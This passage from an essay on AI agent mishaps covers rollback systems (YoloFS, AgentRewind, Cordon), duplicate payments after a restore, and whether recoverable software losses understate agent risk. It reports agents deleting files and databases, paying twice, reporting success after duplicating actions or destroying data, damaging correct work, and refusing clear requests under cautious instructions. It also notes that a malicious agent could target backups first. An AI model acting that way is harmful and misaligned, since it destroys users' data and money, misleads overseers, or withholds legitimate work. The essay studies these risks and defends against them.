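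OverlayFS, an existing Linux feature that also keeps changes in a separate layer, failed at about 50 snapshots in the researchers' tests.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for damage.

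In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The real files were safe because nobody had committed the changes, but the researchers didn't test whether users would have caught these mistakes. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing folder is much harder to spot among hundreds of changed files.

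The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and averaged 0.4 permission prompts per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9 without it. Codex, with its ordinary sandbox, completed all of them and also averaged 0.4 prompts. YoloFS therefore doesn't seem to hinder simple work, but its advantage over Codex has to come from its ability to undo damage.

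### Rewinding the agent together with its files

An agent can also get stuck because of its own earlier mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's conversation and project folder together before each decision by the model. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. It then continues from the restored conversation and files, with the note added.

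In one test, an agent repaired an astronomy library and then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six deliberately broken test files. An agent that carried on from there made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. Starting again restored the originals but discarded the repair. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the faulty command, kept the repair and completed the task.

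The researchers compared these strategies on 82 long engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4. They also removed parts of AgentRewind to see which ones mattered.

| Strategy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
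| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than never rewinding. It left the agent working from an old conversation while the files still contained the abandoned changes. This is a reason to be careful with Claude Code's option to restore only the conversation, although a user who chooses it may well want to keep the current files.

AgentRewind could recognise failure more easily because a checker reported the first unmet requirement after every failed submission. An agent without such a checker may never detect that it should rewind. The gain was smaller on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

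In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

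AgentRewind's note is meant to prevent that repetition. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reviewer model that checks at intervals whether the agent should return to an earlier state. The system also separates general lessons from observations that the restore has made untrue, such as that a certain file exists. It raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods tested against it.

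AgentRewind restores only files in the project folder, and it skips some of those, such as `.env` files, which often hold passwords. If the project folder is a git repository, its history stays as the agent left it. AgentRewind also doesn't undo network requests or changes to outside services. The restore doesn't repeat those requests, because AgentRewind reads the earlier results from its log, but the agent may repeat them afterwards.

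### How a restore can cause a second payment

Suppose the shop's agent saves a checkpoint at 15:00, pays a supplier's €400 invoice at 15:01 and damages some files at 15:03. The user restores the checkpoint. The agent's conversation now ends before the payment, so the agent treats the invoice as unpaid and pays it again, bringing the total paid to €800.

A fixed request identifier, usually called an idempotency key, can prevent a duplicate payment after a restore. Before the first payment, the harness creates a key such as `invoice-1042` and stores it somewhere the restore doesn't rewind. The payment service records the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without making another payment.

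The key must stay the same after the restore. If the agent creates a new key, such as `invoice-1042-retry`, the service will treat the request as new. Wang and colleagues point out that a key computed from the text of a request may also fail if the model rewords the request. A key based on the invoice number avoids this problem.

An agent that checks whether the supplier has been paid can still pay twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this kind of check in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. The episodes involved faults such as lost replies rather than restored checkpoints, but in both cases the agent doesn't know whether its action took effect. The strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when a check could reveal whether it had taken effect, but in 56% when the first request was still on its way. In those cases, the agent found no payment and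 paid again, and then the first payment went through.

Li proves that checking cannot solve this unless the service has a known maximum delay. A lost request and a delayed one look identical until the delayed one arrives. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must eventually resend it, so it will duplicate any request that is delayed long enough. If the agent resends with the same key, the late request has no further effect.

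Duplicates fell from 28% of episodes to 4% when agents could attach a key to every action that changed something. In the remaining 4%, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it when it retried. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something, so their reports are a poor way to find double payments.

Keys also don't help if the agent does something different after the restore. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent gets approval and authorises payment to one supplier, then restores an earlier checkpoint to compare another supplier. It may then ask for approval again or pay the second supplier, and the second payment is a new request with its own key.

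Their remedy is a record of past authorisations that the agent can't edit and the restore doesn't rewind. The program around the agent checks this record, reuses the existing approval and blocks the second supplier. Someone first has to specify which actions belong to the same purchase and which combinations the school forbids, because the program can't work this out from the wording of the requests alone. The researchers proved the core of the design in the proof checker Lean, but they tested the checking program rather than a live agent.

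### Holding back emails and other outward actions

A system can also delay outside effects until a person or program has checked them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies file changes to a temporary copy and holds emails, messages and requests to other services in an outbox. It then checks the task's file changes and pending actions together. If they satisfy its rules, it applies the file changes to the originals and sends what is in the outbox. Otherwise it discards both. Cordon could therefore stop the shop's false cancellation email even after the agent had "sent" it.

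Each item in the outbox has a request identifier and a status, so that Cordon doesn't send it twice after a crash. If Cordon can't tell whether an email went out, it doesn't resend the email but leaves a record for someone to review.

The researchers constructed 45 workflows that each ended in a forbidden action. An agent without protection carried out all 45, versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all of them. The researchers had designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so this is weak evidence that it would stop accidents nobody anticipated. For example, Cordon blocked a clean-up because it deleted more files than a set limit, but that rule would not stop an agent from deleting one irreplaceable file.

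Cordon also undid local changes faster and more thoroughly than git. In 15 trials, it took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume work every time. A git reset followed by `git clean` took 22 milliseconds, and the agent could resume work in only 12 trials, partly because git had not restored some file permissions.

An outbox works better for emails than for requests whose replies the agent needs. An agent that has to create a server and then install software on it can't continue while the first request waits in the outbox. Once Cordon releases an action, people can only compensate for it, and Cordon records what they need to do so. A refund, for example, may arrive after the customer has already paid an overdraft fee, and Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged. In a review, Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using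 compensation in a real agent system.

### What these systems cost

YoloFS copies a file when a command first opens it for writing, and makes a new version if a command opens it again after a later snapshot. Copies of source code take up little space. But if 30 commands in a row change a 2 GB database file, the copies could take up about 60 GB.

The software itself adds little delay. Reading and writing files under YoloFS was about as fast as on an ordinary Linux file system, and committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. Cordon copies the working folder before running a command, so large projects start more slowly. Asking for approval of every risky workflow raised Cordon's average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, but those approvals were very quick, and a user in a meeting could hold up the agent for an hour. The user may also edit the same files while the agent's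 changes are waiting, and Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts between sessions to other tools.

YoloFS replaces many prompts about commands with fewer questions and one list of changed files, which is more informative than the prompts. But users who approve almost every prompt may also approve a list of 300 files without reading it. The agent has already reversed the obvious mistakes, so those left on the list will tend to be ones that looked reasonable to it.

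Committing replaces the original files, and after that the user depends on git or a backup again. Frequent commits keep each review short and let colleagues use the work sooner, but they leave less time to notice a mistake.

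## Whether recoverable software mishaps mislead about the danger of agents

PocketOS got its database back because Railway had a copy that the agent could not reach. Recording the incident as a two-day outage therefore measures Railway's backups as well as the agent's conduct, which is a problem when people use such incidents to judge how dangerous agents are in general.

The argument that these incidents mislead has four steps:

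1. People use and observe agents mostly in software.
2. Software offers unusually many ways to undo a mistake.
3. The harm people observe therefore depends on recovery as well as on what agents do.
4. So a record of small losses in software says little about the harm agents would do where nobody can undo their mistakes.

### Harm as a product of three factors

**expected harm per task = error rate × chance that recovery fails × size of the loss**

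The error rate is the share of tasks in which the agent makes a damaging mistake. The chance that recovery fails is the share of those mistakes that nobody can repair, and the size of the loss is the average damage from an unrepaired mistake.

Suppose two web shops give the same agent the same 10,000 tasks. One has a tested backup in a separate account. The other has no backup of its own and can recover only if its hosting company happens to have a copy. All the figures in this example are invented.

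| | Shop with a separate backup | Shop without one |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that recovery fails | 2% | 80% |
| Size of the loss | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected mistakes | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Chance of no permanent loss at all | 82% | 0.03% |

The expected loss is 40 times higher in the second shop, although the agent behaves identically in both. The first shop will probably finish all 10,000 tasks without a permanent loss, and its owner may conclude that the agent rarely makes serious mistakes. By counting the ten repaired mistakes, the owner could estimate the agent's error rate and the loss to expect without a backup.

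The formula leaves out the cost of successful repairs. If each repair costs $2,000 in staff time and lost sales, the totals become $29,600 and $404,000, and the gap narrows to a factor of about 14.

### How well the four steps hold up

The claim about where people use agents is roughly right. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the sample Anthropic analysed, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Software's share of tasks is probably lower, because coding tasks involve many calls. Agents already work in places with less room for error, though some of this work may have been simulated. Claude rated the average risk at 4.8 out of 10 for a group of calls that involved moving containers of metallic sodium in laboratories and 4.4 for a group that involved displaying patients' medical records, compared with 3.6 for deploying bug fixes to live websites.

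It is harder to show that software is unusually forgiving. One could object that many software losses are already permanent, such as the 40% that Zhong and colleagues found in public reports. That share is probably too high, and there seems to be no comparable figure for agents in other fields. People in those fields can also reverse some mistakes. For example, a bank can sometimes return a payment, and a shop can take back a parcel.

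A better distinction is between stored data that has a surviving copy and effects on people or objects outside the system. *Remediation* (Vanlightly, 2025) gives examples of effects that can't be undone: an email that the wrong person has read, a run of mistaken financial trades and physical damage by a robot. A coding agent can send such an email, so its mistakes are not always reversible even though it works in software.

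Outside software, even stopping an agent can cause a permanent loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The landlord's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly halts the process, but the user loses the deposit because the application is incomplete. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

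Kaya and colleagues' experiments give the clearest evidence that recovery changes the harm people observe. Agents did about as much initial damage on Cassandra as on PostgreSQL, but someone who saw only the permanent losses would think the agents had been harmless on Cassandra.

If the record includes repaired mistakes as well as losses, people can estimate the error rate separately from recovery, so it is too strong to conclude that we can learn little about other settings from small losses. Khurdi did something similar by counting damage whether or not anyone could have repaired it. Llama 3.1 8B caused damage on 7 of 20 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 on one.

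An error rate measured in software work may still not apply elsewhere. Coding agents often get quick feedback from tests and error messages, while an agent negotiating a lease may get none until the contract is signed. Losses in other fields may also be much larger or smaller. Even a complete count of software mishaps would only be a starting point for estimating harm in another field.

### How publicised cases can overstate the danger

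People hear most about failures at badly protected systems, which can make agents look more dangerous than they are. Suppose there are 100 shops like those in the example, 95 with a separate backup and five without. The expected total is 59 permanent losses, 40 of them at the five shops without a separate backup. Someone who took those five as typical would expect eight permanent losses per shop, when the average across all 100 is about 0.6.

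This is a good reason not to use famous incidents to estimate how often ordinary companies lose data. But unprotected companies are the better comparison for judging what agents would do where actions can't be undone, because their losses show what happens when recovery usually fails.

Poor protection can also raise the error rate. An agent that finds a production password can make mistakes that would be impossible without it. A hospital that strictly limits what its agents can access might have fewer damaging mistakes than a careless software company, though its mistakes would be harder to reverse.

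### Whether agents take more care when an action is permanent

If agents were more careful with permanent actions, an error rate measured in software where mistakes can be undone would overstate the danger elsewhere. Ji and colleagues found almost no sign of such care. The agents they tested acted about as often when nobody could undo a mistake. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, found that some agents do change their behavior when an action is permanent.

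The researchers gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched that name. The action was normally irreversible. For 13 older agents, the researchers added a version in which the tool's description said the action could be undone and the agent had a tool for restoring the record.

Some agents went ahead much more often when undo was available. In one set of tasks, the search listed both matches, but the request first named a different, unambiguous record. Four agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often in these tasks. In another set, the search returned only the first match, and the tool's description mentioned this limit. Three agents went ahead 29 to 38 points more often.

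These agents had held back partly because the action was permanent. When they could undo it, they often didn't tell the user enough to know that it might need undoing. Zhao and colleagues accept acting on an unconfirmed assumption if the agent tells the user while the action is still reversible. In the version where the search showed one match but reported that there were two, 12 of the 13 agents acted at least sometimes. Eleven of those 12 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted, so users with a restore tool often wouldn't have known that the agent may have cancelled the wrong flight.

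The three newest models in the study (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) never cancelled a reservation when the search listed or counted a second match. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 listed both reservations and asked which one to cancel, explaining that "cancelling can't be undone". This doesn't show that permanence caused its caution, because the researchers didn't test these three models with reversible actions.

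The newest models also needed some sign that a second reservation existed. When the search returned only the first match, with no indication that there was another, they cancelled that reservation in 93% to 100% of runs. Better judgement would not prevent this kind of mistake, because the search results gave no evidence of the problem.

Agents can also fail to pause when the danger is obvious. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an instruction to archive one file and then permanently delete everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking, deleted the archive it had just created and reported success. The instruction authorised the deletion, but its two halves contradicted each other, so a careful assistant would have checked.

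### Adding caution from outside the model

Operators can make agents more careful. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios and found that instructions on when to quit substantially improved safety.

Such instructions can also stop useful work. Zhao and colleagues added a line that limited agents to actions the user's words authorised. When the search reported a second match but didn't show it, 36 older agents acted in 9% of runs with the added line, down from 54% without it. However, only seven agents became selectively careful. Another 16 acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the request was clear and only one record matched. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) treats matching caution to the actual risk as a separate ability that researchers should measure in coding agents.

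A harness can instead block particular actions. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), researchers falsely accused agents of mistakes, and some agents responded by damaging correct work. A gate in the harness blocked destructive commands until the agent cited new evidence from the workspace or the user confirmed a second time. The gate reduced this over-correction by about 72% across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. A written rule requiring evidence led to fewer false confessions than the gate did, so the gate probably worked more by blocking commands than by improving the agents' judgement.

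These results give some support to the objection that agents will be more careful where mistakes are permanent. But much of that care depends on someone recognising the permanent actions and setting up protection in advance, which may be easier for a command that deletes a file than for an email that commits a company to a contract.

### Whether people supervise more closely

Operators might also watch agents more closely when they can't undo a mistake. Anthropic hasn't measured this directly, but it found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones. Complexity isn't the same as irreversibility, but the difference suggests that people don't always supervise demanding work more closely.

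Experienced users of Claude Code rely more on interrupting the agent than on approving each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Relying on interruption is sensible if mistakes are slow or reversible, but it would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

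Good recovery could make people less careful. Bhatia and Neuman argue that if rollback is easy, developers may let agents guess more often to avoid annoying users with questions. They call this a moral hazard, meaning that protection from the consequences of risks encourages people to take them. They haven't measured this hypothesized effect, and researchers still dispute similar claims about seatbelts and better brakes.

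In the example of the two shops, the backup cuts the chance of failed recovery by a factor of 40. Carelessness would cancel that benefit only if it raised the error rate from 0.1% to 4%, which seems unlikely. The greater danger is that a team gets used to careless settings and then uses them where there is no backup. With a 4% error rate, the shop without a backup would have an expected loss of $16 million.

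### What people learn from near misses

Recoverable mishaps might instead teach people to protect their systems before a serious accident. Research is mixed on whether people learn this way from near misses, events that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, but differently after a failure. In a later experiment, only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that information led people to choose a riskier option. They felt the risk was lower, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of its probability.

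*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) argues that near misses can also make people underestimate the danger of storms. A follow-up, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), found that people took fewer protective measures after reading about a near miss without negative consequences, but those who read about one with obvious negative details did not become less cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and that seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this.

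Other experiments found different effects. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (Rosoff, Cui and John, 2013) found that a near miss made people choose safer options when the researchers described the outcomes as gains.

Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, used real money instead of imagined scenarios. Participants could insure themselves against a wheel with 18 fields, one of which caused a loss. In a near loss, the wheel stopped on a field next to the losing one. Near losses had no significant effect on how much people valued insurance when they stated their prices privately. In a market with other participants, buyers became slightly more cautious after a near loss, raising their bids by about 0.26 units from an average of roughly 2.2.

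The participants knew the exact odds, so they learned nothing new about the risk from a near loss. An agent's operator doesn't know the odds, and a repaired deletion is evidence about them. It shows that the agent can make this mistake and that the backup worked at least once. The operator may reasonably become more confident in the backup, but not in the agent.

Many repaired mishaps aren't near misses in the psychologists' sense, because a shop that restores a table from a tested backup recovered through preparation rather than luck. The DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents fit the definition better, because the data was recovered from copies the owners hadn't known about. Both also caused visible disruption, which may have made complacency less likely. Grigorev added several safeguards, and Railway extended its soft delete to all deletions through its API.

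These changes show that some people learn from recoverable accidents. But Railway's soft delete protects only Railway's customers, not a company that lets agents trade shares or control machinery. There seems to be no experiment on how developers treat an agent after repairing its damage. Bhatia and Neuman suggest recording every rollback permanently and counting it against the agent's reputation, much as aviation programmes record near misses. This would preserve the evidence even if the people involved soon stopped worrying.

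### Reasons for reassurance and alarm

Anthropic describes its overall figures on agent use as reassuring, because most actions are low-risk and reversible and a person is usually involved. It also warns that these averages can hide riskier uses, which it expects to grow as agents spread beyond software. This reassurance is reasonable for the mix of tasks Anthropic measured, but would not apply to a mix with many more irreversible actions.

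Vanlightly draws a more worrying lesson from the Replit deletion and another accident in July 2025: repair tools should not depend on the agent that caused the damage, because it may be wrong about the state of the system. In the other accident, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved the files to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it couldn't find the files.

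An agent that assumes a failed command succeeded could make the same kind of mistake outside software, such as shipping goods when the payment never arrived. But one deleted folder doesn't show how often agents make this mistake, and the agent involved was an early one. The table shows which conclusions the evidence supports and which it doesn't.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
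|---|---|---|
| Few permanent losses in systems with tested, independent backups | Using similar agents in similarly protected systems | That agents make few serious mistakes |
| Many mistakes that people repaired | Expecting some of the same mistakes where there is no undo, at a higher cost | A precise estimate of harm in another field |
| An agent destroyed an unprotected database | That an agent with similar access could do this again | That agents do this often |
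| An agent asked before a permanent action in a test | That it can recognise some risks when its tools reveal them | That it will stop when they don't |

All of this evidence concerns mistakes. An agent trying to cause lasting harm could target the backups first, as ransomware attackers do, so successful recovery from accidents is little reassurance that deliberate damage could be undone.
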